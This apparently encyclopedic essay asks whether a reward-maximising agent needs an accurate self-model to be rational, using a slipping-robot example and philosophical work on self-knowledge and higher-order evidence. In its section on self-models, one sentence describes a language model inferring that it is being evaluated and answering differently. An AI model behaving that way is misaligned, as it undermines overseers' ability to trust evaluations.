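# Does a reward-maximising AI agent need an accurate model of itself to act rationally?

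## Reward-maximising agents, self-models and the meanings of "rational"

In reinforcement learning, a branch of artificial intelligence, an agent receives observations and a numerical reward at each step, and it chooses actions to make its total reward as large as possible. Besides information about the world, the agent may have beliefs about its own body, abilities and future actions, and these can be wrong. For example, a robot may plan a movement without knowing that its arm is bent, or a language model may attempt a task that it wrongly believes it can do. Some of these errors lower the agent's reward, some make no difference, and a few may raise it. Philosophers and computer scientists disagree about whether an agent with false beliefs about itself can still be rational, in part because they mean different things by "rational".

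### The agent and its reward

The agent works in a loop, which Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, describes as follows. The agent keeps an internal state, a running summary of what it has observed so far. Its policy, the rule that leads from that summary to an action, picks what to do next. The environment responds with a new observation, the agent updates its summary, and the loop begins again. At each step *t* the agent also collects a reward *R*, which depends on the current state *s* and the chosen action *a*. If π stands for the policy, the expected total reward from a starting state is

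$$V_\pi(s_0)=\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T}R(s_t,a_t)\;\middle|\;s_0,\pi\right]$$

where *T* is the last step and the symbol 𝔼 stands for an average over everything that chance may bring, with each outcome weighted by its probability. The best policy is the one with the highest value of *V*.

The probabilities in this formula are those of the real environment, and the agent usually does not know them. An agent that plans ahead has to use its own estimates instead, and some of those are about itself, so a false self-model can make its plans worse. Not every agent plans ahead. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026), a textbook, treats a model of the environment as optional, since an agent can also learn by trial and error how much reward each action tends to lead to. Planning agents are the clearer case, though. The essay *Model-based RL, Desires, Brains, Wireheading* describes one that learns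 from experience to predict both itself and its world, then takes the actions it predicts will lead to high reward. Butlin (2023), in *Reinforcement learning and artificial agency*, argues that systems which search ahead through a model in this way can act for reasons. If they can, it makes sense to ask whether their reasons are good.

A system trained by reward need not be trying to get reward. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) mentions a game-playing agent that was rewarded for collecting a coin and learned only to run to the right. The question therefore concerns agents that choose their actions to maximise total reward. Even these agents may not reach the maximum. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan, 2024) quotes the field's standard textbook, in which Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto write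 that the agent always tries to increase its reward but may never get as much as it could.

### What a self-model is about

Abel and colleagues also observe that reinforcement learning has precise, widely shared models of environments but no agreed model of an agent. The term "self-model" has no single definition either. Roboticists use it for a representation of a robot's physical shape and structure, as *Learning High-Fidelity Robot Self-Model with Articulated 3D Gaussian Splatting* (2025) does. In the wider sense that matters for rationality, a self-model is whatever an agent represents about its body and hardware, abilities, future actions, beliefs and goals, or present situation.

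The body is the easiest of these to picture. In *Teaching Robots to Build Simulations of Themselves*, Hu, Lin and Lipson (2023) recorded 12,000 data points as a robot arm with four joints moved in front of a single camera. A neural network learned from these data to predict which points in space the arm fills at any setting of its joints. The robot could then use the network to plan movements, such as tracing a spiral with its tip or reaching a target without hitting an obstacle.

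Knowing one's body is different from knowing what one can do with it. A robot's self-model may include the correct length of every limb but a wrong estimate of how often the robot slips. For a system without a body, ability mostly means which tasks it can complete. Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, asked language models to estimate their probability of succeeding at a given task, and every model they tested was overconfident.

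An agent's future actions matter because the value of a step taken now often depends on the steps that follow it. *Universal AI maximizes Variational Empowerment* (2025) describes Self-AIXI, a theoretical agent related to Marcus Hutter's mathematical ideal AIXI. Self-AIXI predicts its own later behaviour instead of planning every sequence of actions. *The Self-Execution Benchmark* (2025) similarly tests how well a language model can predict whether it would refuse a request or how hard it would find a question.

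An agent can also represent its own beliefs and goals. A robot that has marked its map as complete when the map has gaps holds a false higher-order belief, which is a belief about its own beliefs. An agent can also represent its present situation, which language model researchers discuss under the term "situational awareness". *Exploring Consciousness in LLMs* (2025) defines a model as situationally aware if it knows facts about itself, can draw inferences about its circumstances and acts on what it knows. For example, a model might work out that it is being evaluated and answer differently as a result.

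A self-model can be incomplete or imprecise without being false. When Hu and colleagues retrained their network on images of the arm's tip alone, the resulting model left out the rest of the arm but was accurate enough to steer the tip along the spiral. To avoid obstacles, they also needed a model of the whole arm, because the elbow could hit things too. They then replaced one part of the arm with a bent one, which made the old model false about the arm's position until they retrained it on new images. An imprecise model can still be correct. If a robot records its reach as "between 60 and 70 centimetres" and the true figure is 64, the record is correct, and whether it is precise enough depends on the task.

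An incomplete model can do the same harm as a false one. If a robot's program has no entry for slipping, the robot will plan as if the program listed the chance of slipping as zero.

### The slipping robot

In a variant of cliff walking, a textbook exercise in reinforcement learning, a robot has to get from one end of a cliff edge to the other. It can take a 10-step path along the edge or a 14-step detour inland, where it cannot fall. Each step gives a reward of −1, and a fall gives a further −100 and ends the run. The robot has a 2.5% chance of slipping and falling at each step along the edge, but it believes that it never slips. Here "believes" means only that the robot's planner uses a slip chance of zero.

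The first step gives a reward of −1 on either route, so the robot has to compare total rewards to choose between them. It estimates a total of −10 for the cliff path and −14 for the detour, so it takes the cliff path.

The true average is much worse. Let *p* be the chance of a fall at each cliff step. The robot gets through all ten steps with probability (1 − *p*)¹⁰, so it falls with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)¹⁰. Because a fall cuts the run short, the average number of steps is a little under ten: it is the fall probability divided by *p*. Putting the cost of the steps and the cost of falling together gives

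$$V(p)=-\left[1-(1-p)^{10}\right]\left(\frac{1}{p}+100\right)$$

At *p* = 0.025 the robot falls in about 22.4% of runs and takes 8.9 steps on average. Its expected total is therefore −8.9 − 22.4, or about −31. The detour would have scored −14, so the robot loses about 17 points per run because of the error.

The same formula shows how wrong the robot could be about its chance of falling without losing reward. The two routes look equally good to it when *V*(*p*) = −14, at a believed fall chance of about 0.43% per step. If it believes the chance is any higher, it takes the detour.

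| Believed chance of a fall at each cliff step | Total the robot expects on the cliff path | Route it takes | Total it really averages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −10 | cliff path | −31.3 |
| 0.2% | −11.9 | cliff path | −31.3 |
| 1% | −19.1 | detour | −14 |
| 2.5% (the true figure) | −31.3 | detour | −14 |
| 20% | −93.7 | detour | −14 |

A robot that believes it has a 20% chance of falling at each step overstates the danger eightfold, while the robot in the second row is off by only about two percentage points. Yet the 20% robot earns exactly as much reward as a robot with perfect self-knowledge would. The self-model affects reward only through the choice of route, and most of the possible errors don't change that choice.

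### Four meanings of "rational"

Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi (2023), in *(Ir)rationality in AI*, surveyed how AI researchers use the word "rational" and found no unified definition. Four meanings matter in judging whether these robots are rational: choosing well given one's beliefs, believing well, being successful, and being well designed. Below, the overconfident robot is the one that believes it never slips, and the overcautious robot is the one that believes it has a 20% chance of slipping.

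Philosophers usually use "instrumental rationality" to mean choosing well given one's beliefs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Instrumental Rationality* (2013) gives the example of someone who wants a gin and tonic and mixes the tonic with petrol, mistakenly believing that the bottle holds gin. The action fits the person's aims and beliefs, even though the facts give them reason not to do it. Both robots are rational in this sense, because each chooses the better option by its own figures: the overconfident robot prefers −10 to −14, and the overcautious one prefers −14 to −94. Barkan and colleagues found a similar pattern in language models, whose decisions were roughly rational given their own estimates of success but often poor because those estimates were too high.

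Even a careful definition can shift between this meaning and a more demanding one. Russell and Subramanian's *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* describes a perfectly rational agent as one that maximises expected utility (here, total reward). The probabilities come from the agent's own beliefs, so the agent need not be omniscient, and the overconfident robot counts as perfectly rational. But the paper's formal definition ranks agents by the utility they would actually produce across a range of environments to which the designer assigns probabilities. If the designer knows about the slipping, the overconfident robot is not perfectly rational by this definition.

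Believing well, or epistemic rationality, depends on evidence. The seminar notes *Against Epistemic Teleology, Pt. 1* (2011) use the philosopher Thomas Kelly's definition, on which one believes what one's evidence strongly supports and refrains from believing what is improbable given that evidence. Judging whether the robots believe well therefore requires their histories as well as their numbers. Suppose that each has taken 30 steps along cliff edges without falling. A robot with a 2.5% slip chance would have such a record about 47% of the time, and a robot that never slips would always have it. The record thus favours the overconfident robot's belief over the truth by about two to one, though it is far too short to justify certainty. A robot with a 20% slip chance would have such a record only about once in 800 times. On this evidence, believing in a 20% slip chance, which loses the robot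 no points, is much less reasonable than believing that it never slips, which loses it 17 points a run.

The verdict is reversed if the robot's own history contradicts its confidence. Skipper, in *Unifying Epistemic and Practical Rationality*, discusses Charlie, who has eaten soap many times and hated it every time, but is still confident that the next bar will taste great. Skipper grants that Charlie acts rationally in one sense when he eats it, since he does what he thinks best. In another sense he acts irrationally, because he ignores his past experience. An overconfident robot with ten falls in its records would be in the same position. Skipper's stricter standard bases the best action on the beliefs that would be rational to hold, so the robot's choice of route would also be irrational by that standard.

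A third meaning of "rational" concerns results. Ecological rationality, a research programme in psychology described in *Naturalism, tractability and the adaptive toolbox*, judges ways of reasoning by how well they work in the real world. In *Cognitive success*, working well means finding as many relevant truths as possible with few mistakes and little effort, while for a reward-maximiser the measure is the reward it actually receives. By that measure, the overcautious robot is fully successful and the overconfident one is not. The reward has to be averaged over runs, because in 78% of them the overconfident robot reaches the other side and scores −10, which beats the −14 of the detour. Someone who watched only a handful of runs could easily take it for the better robot.

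Finally, one can ask whether an agent is well designed. Russell and Subramanian call a program bounded-optimal if no other program that the same machine can run would do better on average in the environments it is meant for. This standard applies to the program's performance across all those environments, so a single trip along one cliff is weak evidence of whether the program meets it. Suppose that at some cliffs the detour is 40 steps long. The edge is the better route there, since −31 is better than −40, and the overconfident robot takes it. The overcautious robot expects −94 on the edge, so it walks the 40 steps, and its error now loses it about 9 points. If more than about two thirds of the cliffs have the long detour, the overconfident program scores higher on average than the overcautious one.

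A program with the true slip chance would do better than both on such a mixture, but an approximate figure would be enough. Any believed slip chance between 0.43% and about 3.7% leads to the best route at both kinds of cliff. That range is much narrower than for the single cliff, where every figure from 0.43% to 100% did equally well. If measuring the slip chance takes memory or time that the robot does not have, a program with a rough figure built in may be the best it can run.

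## The view that rationality requires knowing one's own mind

By the standards described so far, a robot's mistake about itself, such as overestimating its grip, is no worse than a mistake about anything else, such as overestimating the firmness of the cliff. Many philosophers make an exception for knowledge of one's own mind. They hold that a rational agent must know what it believes, just as it must avoid contradicting itself.

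### Three possible requirements

Barnett, in *Self-Knowledge Requirements and Moore's Paradox* (2021), distinguishes several versions of this demand. Take an agent that believes some claim *p*, for instance that it will rain. From strongest to weakest, rationality might require the agent

- to know that it believes *p*;
- to believe that it believes *p*;
- not to believe that it doesn't believe *p*.

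If *B* stands for "the agent believes that" and *K* for "the agent knows that", these become

$$Bp\rightarrow KBp,\qquad Bp\rightarrow BBp,\qquad \neg(Bp\land B\neg Bp)$$

Knowing something includes believing it, so an agent that always knows what it believes has true beliefs about its own beliefs. If it also held false beliefs about them, it would contradict itself. The requirement to avoid such false beliefs is much easier to meet than the other two, because an agent that never considers what it believes can't be wrong about it.

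The stronger requirements are very demanding. If an agent must know each of its beliefs, it must also know that it has that knowledge, and so on, so a single belief about rain requires an endless series of further knowledge. Barnett doesn't base his case on this problem, because the ordinary logical rule that one must believe whatever follows from one's beliefs also requires infinitely many beliefs. Smithies defends a self-knowledge requirement in *Belief and Self-Knowledge* (2016), but limits it to agents that take some view on whether they believe *p*, so infants and animals that have no concept of belief don't violate it.

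Even the ban on errors would treat beliefs about one's own mind differently from other beliefs. Philosophers often imagine a brain in a vat, to which a computer feeds false experiences. The brain believes that it has hands, and most philosophers would call that belief reasonable, given its experiences. If the ban holds, a false belief about one's own beliefs can never be reasonable in this way. Smithies accepts that a demon could deceive someone about the outside world without making them any less rational, while deceiving them about their own beliefs would make them less rational.

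### Shoemaker's self-blind agent

The philosopher Sydney Shoemaker argued that a rational agent must be able to know its own beliefs without inferring them from its behaviour. He imagined a man called George, who is as rational and intelligent as anyone and has the concept of belief, but can learn what he believes only the way other people learn it, by watching what he does. Shoemaker called this condition self-blindness. If George sees himself pick up an umbrella, for example, he can infer that he expects rain.

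Shoemaker then tried to show that nobody could tell George from an ordinary person. According to Parrott (2017), in *Self-Blindness and Self-Knowledge*, the argument starts from George's understanding that to believe something is to take it as true. So whenever he would say yes if asked whether it is raining, he will also say yes if asked whether he believes it is raining. He can also see that it would be absurd to say "It is raining, but I don't believe that it is", so he never does. *A guide to Shoemaker's 'Self-knowledge and inner sense'* (2004) adds that George plans on the assumption that it is raining, and knows that people who believe it is raining plan that way. Since it often helps to let others know what he is about to do, he will sometimes find it useful to tell them "I believe it's raining".

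Shoemaker asked why evolution would have given humans a separate faculty for knowing their own beliefs if self-blind people would act just like everyone else. He concluded that no such faculty exists, and that any creature with enough rationality, intelligence and concepts already has self-knowledge.

Amy Kind objects to this argument, as Barnett reports, on the grounds that two agents can behave alike and still differ in their minds, unless one assumes that a mind is nothing more than behaviour. *A guide to Shoemaker's 'Self-knowledge and inner sense'* raises a different doubt. George has the concept of belief by stipulation, and perhaps nobody can have that concept without access to their own beliefs. In that case George would be impossible because of what the concept requires, and a creature without the concept could still have beliefs it knew nothing about.

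Barnett denies that George would behave like everyone else. He has George sit a true-or-false exam on which he can't change an answer later. The first statement is that George does not currently expect rain. He does expect it, because he has good evidence about the weather, but he infers that he doesn't from having left his umbrella at home, so he marks the statement as true. An ordinary person in his position would know that they expected rain and leave it blank. Further down, George finds the statement "It will rain" and marks that as true as well. He wants his answers to fit together, but he can't manage this without knowing what he believes.

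If this is right, a rational agent can be self-blind, though it will sometimes do worse as a result, as George does when he loses marks on the exam. Self-knowledge is then useful to him in the way good eyesight is, and an agent can have bad eyesight without being irrational.

### Revising one's beliefs

Shoemaker also argued that changing one's mind rationally requires self-knowledge. Blackwood (2020) summarises the argument in *Expressivism, self-knowledge, and rational agency*. To revise its beliefs rationally, an agent needs beliefs about what it currently believes, a desire to keep those beliefs consistent, and beliefs about which changes would make them consistent. Suppose a traveller believes that her train leaves on a Sunday, then learns that the station is closed on Sundays. On Shoemaker's view, she has to know that she holds the first belief to see that something must change.

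Tyler Burge makes a more limited claim, about what he calls critical reasoning. A critical reasoner reviews her beliefs and her reasons for them, and drops a belief if the reasons turn out to be poor. If her judgements about what she believes, and why, were usually false, she would be reviewing beliefs she didn't hold and reasons that had never influenced her, and the review could not guide her actual beliefs. As Blackwood explains, Burge infers that such judgements must normally be true, that their truth can't be a matter of luck, and that the reasoner must be entitled to rely on them.

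"Normally true" is weaker than any of the three requirements in that it allows occasional errors. An auditor who sometimes misreads a figure can still audit a company's books. Burge's argument therefore supports general accuracy about one's own beliefs, at least for agents that examine their own reasoning, but it gives no reason to call every error irrational.

### It will rain, but I don't believe it

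The best-known argument for a stricter requirement starts from a puzzle that the philosopher G. E. Moore noticed. The sentence "It will rain, but I don't believe it will rain" can be true, since it often rains when people don't expect it to, but asserting it would be absurd. Smithies thinks believing it would be just as irrational, and that only a self-knowledge requirement can explain why.

Believing the whole sentence includes believing that it will rain, which makes the second half false, so the belief makes itself false. Smithies points out that this can't be the full explanation. Suppose that Moore has lost his memory and forgotten his own name. He can see that it is raining, and he has good evidence that a man called Moore doesn't believe it. He can then reasonably believe "Moore doesn't believe it's raining, but it is". That belief also makes itself false, but Moore can't know this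 because he doesn't know that the belief is about him.

In the ordinary case, by contrast, a person can know that they hold the belief and work out from this that it is false. The explanation assumes that people can know what they believe. If rational agents could be ignorant of their own beliefs, some could reasonably believe Moore's sentence. Smithies holds that no rational agent can, and concludes that rationality requires self-knowledge.

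He extends the conclusion from the whole sentence to its halves. If it is rational to believe each of two claims with enough confidence, it is generally rational to believe both together. But nobody can rationally believe Moore's sentence as a whole. So nobody can rationally make the error that the ban rules out, which is to believe that it will rain while also believing that they don't believe it.

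Smithies explains the requirement with a theory of introspection. He argues that believing something gives a person a reason to believe that they believe it, just as being in pain gives them a reason to believe that they are in pain. Everyone who has the belief has this reason, and misleading evidence can't cancel it.

### Sylvie and the Oracle

Barnett rejects the starting point, that it is always irrational to hold a belief that one can see would be false if one held it. In his example, Sylvie knows that an Oracle's past predictions have all come true. The Oracle now predicts that Sylvie will not, at this moment, come to believe any new conjunctions, meaning statements of the form "A and B". Sylvie has every reason to trust the prediction, so she has excellent grounds for the statement "The Oracle predicts that I won't now believe any new conjunctions, and the prediction is true". But that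 statement is a new conjunction, so if she believes it, it is false.

Barnett thinks Sylvie should believe the conjunction anyway, because it follows from two things she rightly believes. He explains why this seems so odd by distinguishing holding a belief from causing oneself to hold it. If someone offers a cash prize for believing that a tree has exactly 224,618 leaves, it is rational to press a button that produces the belief, though the belief itself would be irrational. For Sylvie, believing the conjunction is rational, but if she wants only true beliefs, she shouldn't press a button that makes her believe it. She is working out whether the conjunction is true, rather than choosing which beliefs to give herself, and her evidence supports it.

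Similarly, a self-blind agent might have strong evidence that it will rain and strong but misleading evidence that she doesn't expect rain. On Barnett's view, she could rationally believe Moore's sentence, although she would be foolish to make herself believe it.

A defender of self-knowledge requirements can insist that Sylvie should not believe the conjunction, but Barnett argues that this undermines the defender's own case. If Sylvie may believe each half without believing the conjunction, then a self-blind agent may rationally believe that it will rain and, separately, that she doesn't believe it will rain, even if it would be irrational to believe the whole of Moore's sentence. The defender could say instead that Sylvie faces a dilemma because rationality requires her both to believe the conjunction and not to believe it. But then a self-blind agent may face a dilemma too, and the argument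 no longer guarantees that she has any rational way to think about her own beliefs.

### Sadie's exam

Barnett still has to explain why it is absurd to assert Moore's sentence if believing it can be rational. He answers with another true-or-false exam. Sadie wants the highest score she can get. She earns a small bonus for each true statement she marks as true and receives a heavy penalty for each false statement she marks as true. The first statement is "It will rain, but I, Sadie, don't believe that it will rain." It seems that she shouldn't mark this as true, even if her own behaviour suggests that it is.

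The reason, according to Barnett, is that marking the statement would be evidence about what Sadie believes. Some invented figures show how this works. Let the bonus be 1 point and the penalty 9, so that marking a statement pays only if it is more than 90% likely to be true. Suppose that Sadie is self-blind and sure that it will rain, and that her behaviour makes her 95% confident that she doesn't believe it will. So far, the statement looks safe to mark. But she also knows that with so much at stake she would mark it nine times out of ten if she believed in the rain, and only once in a hundred times if she didn't. If she does mark it, the probability that it is true is

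$$\frac{0.95\times 0.01}{0.95\times 0.01+0.05\times 0.9}\approx 0.17$$

which is far below 90%. In the language of decision theory the act is not ratifiable: it stops looking best once she supposes that she will do it.

Ordinary assertion is like Sadie's exam, because people who assert falsehoods lose other people's trust. Moore's sentence would therefore be absurd to assert whether or not it was irrational to believe.

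Changing the stakes tests this explanation. In another of Barnett's cases, the penalty is no larger than the bonus, so people will mark statements they merely think likely, which makes a mark weak evidence of belief. Suppose Sadie would now mark the statement in 60% of cases even if she didn't believe it would rain. The same calculation then gives a probability of about 93%, and she needs only 50%. A rational self-blind agent could therefore mark Moore's sentence as true on such an exam, whereas someone with ordinary self-knowledge who expected rain would not, because they would know its second half was false.

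### What defenders can answer

Smithies replies that when evidence supports Moore's sentence, it is "finkish", meaning that it disappears when one tries to use it. Before a person believes that it will rain, they may have evidence both that it will and that they don't believe it will. Once they form the belief, they acquire a decisive reason to think that they have it, and they lose the evidence that they don't. So the evidence can support the sentence, but nobody can rationally believe the sentence on the basis of that evidence.

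The reply works well for people with normal introspection. Barnett grants that Sylvie, if she can introspect, will notice her new belief and begin to doubt the Oracle. The reply works less well for George. After he comes to expect rain, the umbrella is still at home, and he still can't introspect what he expects. Smithies has to say that George's belief gives George a reason to think he has it, even though he can detect it only by observing his own behaviour. Anyone who doubts that rationality requires self-knowledge would doubt this too.

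A second defence is that the requirement describes ideal rationality. Smithies allows that people can be rational in trusting misleading evidence about their own beliefs, if we make allowance for human limitations, but he holds that they still fall short of the ideal. In *Self-Knowledge and Ideal Rationality* (2021), Gertler asks what such an ideal tells us about thinkers with limits. In her view, people always learn what they believe by inference from evidence, and evidence can mislead even a perfect reasoner. Beings that never make mistakes about their own beliefs are never in that position. The same doubt applies to any machine that has to infer its own internal states from partial records.

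Finally, a defender can treat self-knowledge as a basic requirement that doesn't follow from any other. Barnett leaves this open. He argues that an agent could be consistent and choose its means well while being wrong about its own beliefs, so a self-knowledge requirement would be an additional one and need its own argument. He thinks Moore's sentence doesn't provide that argument.

### Does rationality need reflection?

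Burge and Shoemaker assume that looking over one's beliefs makes them more rational. Kornblith, in *Epistemic Justification and Reflection*, objects that reflection is one psychological process among others and only sometimes reliable. When a belief conflicts with one's opinion of that belief, one may need to change the opinion rather than the belief. People can also use reflection to protect bad beliefs, by finding reasons to be satisfied with them. A review of Kornblith's *Second Thoughts and the Epistemological Enterprise* quotes him as calling reflection "a mixed bag". He also argues there that people who ask themselves why they believe something often make up the answer without realising they are doing so.

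Ambardekar (2024) notes that Kornblith values a way of forming beliefs only for its reliability. Kornblith's examples will be less persuasive to someone who thinks that understanding one's own reasons is valuable in itself. But Burge argued that reflection gives an agent rational control over its reasoning, and reflection can't do that if the reasons it produces are made up.

The claim that reflection makes beliefs rational also risks a regress, an objection Blackwood raises against Burge and Shoemaker. If a belief is rational only because a higher-order judgement has approved it, something must make that judgement rational too. If the judgement needs approval from a further judgement, the series never ends. If it can be rational without approval, then approval isn't necessary for rationality, and ordinary beliefs might not need it either. The regress doesn't affect the ban on errors, which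 an agent can satisfy without reviewing anything.

An automatic process could also do much of what Shoemaker thinks requires self-knowledge. A robot's database might contain two entries for the same door, "open" and "closed". A routine could find the conflict and delete the older entry, making the database consistent again even though nothing in the robot represents the fact that it believed either entry. Blackwood defends a similar view of humans, drawing on the philosopher Donald Davidson. Each belief gets its content from its connections to many others, so a creature whose states were thoroughly inconsistent would have no identifiable beliefs at all. Having beliefs therefore already involves a good deal of consistency, which no one has to oversee.

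A defender of Burge can point out that the routine cannot question its own rule. If the robot's newer sensor is broken, the routine will delete the correct entry every time. An engineer could fix this by having the robot record which sensor each entry came from and how reliable that sensor is. But the robot would then represent facts about its own beliefs, and would begin to acquire the self-knowledge that the routine was supposed to replace. How much self-knowledge an agent needs depends on how often its built-in rules fail.

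In *Rational Agency without Self-Knowledge* (2017), Roelofs questions another of Burge's claims, that a critical reasoner needs the concept "I". According to Burge, the concept marks the beliefs that one's own criticism should change immediately. If I find a mistake in my reasoning, I change my mind, but if I find one in yours, I have to persuade you. Roelofs describes a couple, Alfie and Bettie, whose brain implants automatically give each the gist of the other's evidence and let each correct the other's beliefs directly. If Bettie concludes "we don't need bread" and Alfie knows that they do, the conclusion changes immediately. For this couple, "we" marks the beliefs that criticism should change immediately, and neither has to know which of the two they are.

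Roelofs applies the idea to a pair of AI systems, Alphex and Betex, which have never thought of themselves as individuals. To act as one agent, they may need to make promises on each other's behalf, and it isn't obvious how a system that doesn't know which one it is could authorise this. Roelofs suggests that each could promise to honour the other's commitments if it turns out to be Betex. The first such promise might bind only weakly, but repeated rounds could build up a full commitment. Alphex and Betex would then not need to single themselves out as individuals, but they would still have to know what "we" believe.

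### What the view implies for a machine

We have to decide which of a machine's states are beliefs before we can apply any of these requirements to it. Gertler notes that Smithies counts a person as believing something if they are disposed to judge it true when they consider the question, while a more common view also includes how they act, reason and react. These two views can give different results for a machine. Suppose a delivery robot's route planner treats a door as locked, but its speech program outputs "open" when someone asks. The robot believes that the door is open if only its answer counts, but its belief is at best divided if its actions count too.

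Neither description involves a false belief about a belief. To have one, the robot must also represent what it believes. If it keeps a status table that lists "no information" for the door while its planner treats the door as locked, it breaks even the ban on errors. Like George, it may end up worse off because of the mistake, for instance by making a trip to check a door it already has information about.

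A simpler robot with no status table would fail the requirement to know its beliefs whenever it had a belief, but it would never break the ban on errors. The ban is therefore an odd standard of self-knowledge, because a designer could make a machine meet it by deleting the machine's record of its own beliefs. Burge could reply that such a machine isn't a critical reasoner, in which case his requirement would apply only to machines that examine their own reasoning.

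The requirements also leave out most of what a self-model covers. Barnett discusses only beliefs about beliefs, though he remarks that a defender may have to include other mental states to avoid being arbitrary. For a machine, those would include its goals and intentions, but not its arms, its battery or its skill at a task. Like the brain in a vat that believes it has hands, a robot can be wrong about the shape of its arm without being irrational.

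The same goes for the slipping robot. Its mistaken belief that it never slips loses it about 17 points per run, but the belief is about its footing rather than its mind, so holding it is not irrational on this view. The overcautious robot is not irrational on this view either.

The verdict changes if the robot keeps a log of its own estimates and the log is wrong. If the planner uses a slip chance of zero while the log lists the estimate as 2.5%, the robot takes the same cliff path and loses the same 17 points, but it now has a false belief about its own belief. Burge's concern also becomes practical, because when the robot checks the logged estimate against its record of falls, the two agree, so it does not correct the planner's zero. A routine that directly adjusted the planner's figure after each fall would avoid this problem without a log.

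If the two figures are swapped, the planner uses the true 2.5% and the log lists zero. The robot then takes the detour and averages −14, the best average score available, but it is still irrational under the ban on higher-order errors.

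## The view that evidence decides, even when it misleads

Evidentialism is the view that only evidence for a claim can make it rational to believe the claim. It treats beliefs about oneself like beliefs about the weather, so whether an agent's self-model is rational depends on whether the agent's evidence supports it, not on whether it is true. An evidentialist might therefore object to a robot that is wrong about its footing, if the robot's evidence doesn't support its belief, while someone who holds only that a rational agent must know its own mind would not. What the agent wants makes no difference, which is why the philosopher Thomas Kelly denies that rational belief is a means to the believer's goals, according to *Evidential Support and Instrumental Rationality* (Brössel, Eder and Huber 2013).

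### Two slip logs

Suppose two robots of the same make each walk 1,000 steps on a practice floor, where slipping does no harm, and each slips 25 times. The first robot's slip sensor has passed every self-test but has a hidden fault, so its log shows no slips. The second robot's sensor works and its log lists all 25 slips, but its planner ignores the log and sets its chance of slipping to zero.

A simple Bayesian estimate shows what each log supports. Before looking at the log, treat every slip chance from 0 to 100% as equally likely. After *k* recorded slips in *n* steps, the estimated chance of slipping at the next step is then

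$$\hat p=\frac{k+1}{n+2}$$

The clean log gives 1/1,002, or about 0.1%. The log with 25 slips gives 26/1,002, or about 2.6%, close to the true figure of 2.5%.

Both robots now reach the cliff and take the route along the edge, the first expecting a total reward of about −11 and the second −10. They do equally badly there, but an evidentialist judges them differently because the first robot's belief fits everything it has observed, while the second's conflicts with its own log.

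Suppose a memory fault changes the first robot's estimate of its slip chance from 0.1% to 2.5%, which happens to be the true figure. The robot now takes the detour and scores better, but its belief has become irrational because it conflicts with the robot's log. A robot with a 2.5% slip chance would produce such a clean log only about once in 100 billion tries if its sensor worked.

This verdict depends on the robot's reasons for trusting its sensor. If the robot had started out thinking there was even a 1% chance that the sensor was dead, the clean log would have raised that probability to about 91%. A dead sensor always produces a clean log, whereas a working one would produce one only about once in a thousand times, assuming the robot initially considered every possible chance of slipping equally likely. The self-tests matter because they make the robot's initial suspicion much smaller.

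Even a clean log doesn't support a slip chance of exactly zero, since the formula gives a positive number however long the log is. The philosopher David Christensen (2007) argues similarly in *Does Murphy's Law Apply in Epistemology?* that a thinker who has never made a mistake in reasoning could still make one next time, so a perfect record can't justify certainty.

### When an agent should doubt its own reasoning

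A sensor fault affects the information an agent reasons from, but the reasoning itself may also be faulty. Philosophers call evidence about the reliability of one's own thinking "higher-order evidence". Christensen, in *Rationality for the Self-Aware*, gives the example of Amelia, who is flying an unpressurised plane and works out from her instruments that she has enough fuel to reach Sitka. She then notices that she is at 11,000 feet, where pilots run a high risk of hypoxia, a shortage of oxygen that impairs judgement without the person noticing. Christensen argues that she should become less confident that she has enough fuel, even though she is in fact unaffected and her calculation is correct.

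Amelia can't reassure herself by reasoning that the instruments show enough fuel and she calculated the same thing, so hypoxia hasn't harmed her calculation. She would be using the suspect calculation to check itself. Christensen proposes a rule called Independence, under which an agent should assess the reliability of its reasoning without relying on that reasoning.

Someone on the ground with the same instrument readings, and the same evidence that Amelia may be hypoxic, could reasonably be sure that she has enough fuel. Her altitude gives them no reason to doubt their own arithmetic. The same evidence can therefore justify one agent in being more confident than another, depending on whose reasoning it concerns.

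How much doubt it takes to change a decision depends on the stakes. Imagine a third robot with good grip, a working sensor and an accurate clean log. It correctly calculates a slip chance of 0.1% and prefers the edge. Then it receives a warning that its processor is overheating, which often garbles such calculations. To keep the example simple, assume that if the robot has miscalculated, the log really supports 2.5%. If *q* is its confidence that it calculated correctly, it should expect a total on the edge of

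$$-10.95\,q-31.3\,(1-q)$$

This beats the detour's −14 only if *q* is above about 85%. Below that, the robot should take the detour, even though its calculation was right and it will score about 3 points less. On Christensen's view, a robot that ignored the warning would earn more in this case by being less rational.

### The case for letting sound reasoning stand

Other philosophers think Amelia may stay confident, because her instrument readings show that she has enough fuel and the altitude doesn't change the arithmetic.

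The argument is strongest for a mathematical proof. Christensen imagines proving a theorem after having coffee with a friend, Jocko. A trusted colleague then tells him that Jocko has been drugging people's coffee. The drug makes 99% of people prone to reasoning errors they don't notice, and the other 1% are immune. A defender of sound reasoning can argue that an immune person has a flawless proof, while the others only seem to themselves to have one, so the immune person has no reason to treat the proof as defective. Titelbaum, in *Rationality's Fixed Point*, reaches a similar conclusion about two equally informed people who disagree. He holds that whoever assessed the evidence correctly should not budge.

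Christensen grants that the immune person is in a better position, having made no mistake. But he thinks it would still be irrational for them to stay fully confident, because people affected by the drug notice nothing wrong. He also considers a thinker that has only moderate trust in its own abilities but could be certain of every theorem it proved. After 10,000 theorems, it could conclude that it had made no errors and must be extraordinarily reliable, even though no one had checked its proofs. That would be like testing a fuel gauge against the fuel level when the gauge is the only source of information about the level.

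Christensen accepts that his view also has a drawback. Suppose Amelia is sure of two facts about her friends' birthdays and correctly deduces a third from them. If the risk of hypoxia makes her doubt the third while she stays sure of the first two, she breaks the laws of probability, because she is less confident in a conclusion than in the premises that entail it. Christensen thinks she should doubt the third fact anyway, but that her beliefs will be imperfect whatever she does. An agent with limited information may be unable to respect logic, follow its evidence and match its confidence to its own reliability all at once.

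He still thinks the quality of the first-order reasoning matters. If a good reasoner and a poor one reach the same belief and have the same grounds for self-doubt, the good reasoner's belief is more rational.

For decisions, the pilot's case favours Christensen. Pilots can't usefully follow a rule of ignoring hypoxia warnings whenever their calculations are sound, because bad calculations also look sound to a hypoxic pilot. A defender of sound reasoning can reply that this shows only which rule is safer to follow, not what the evidence supports.

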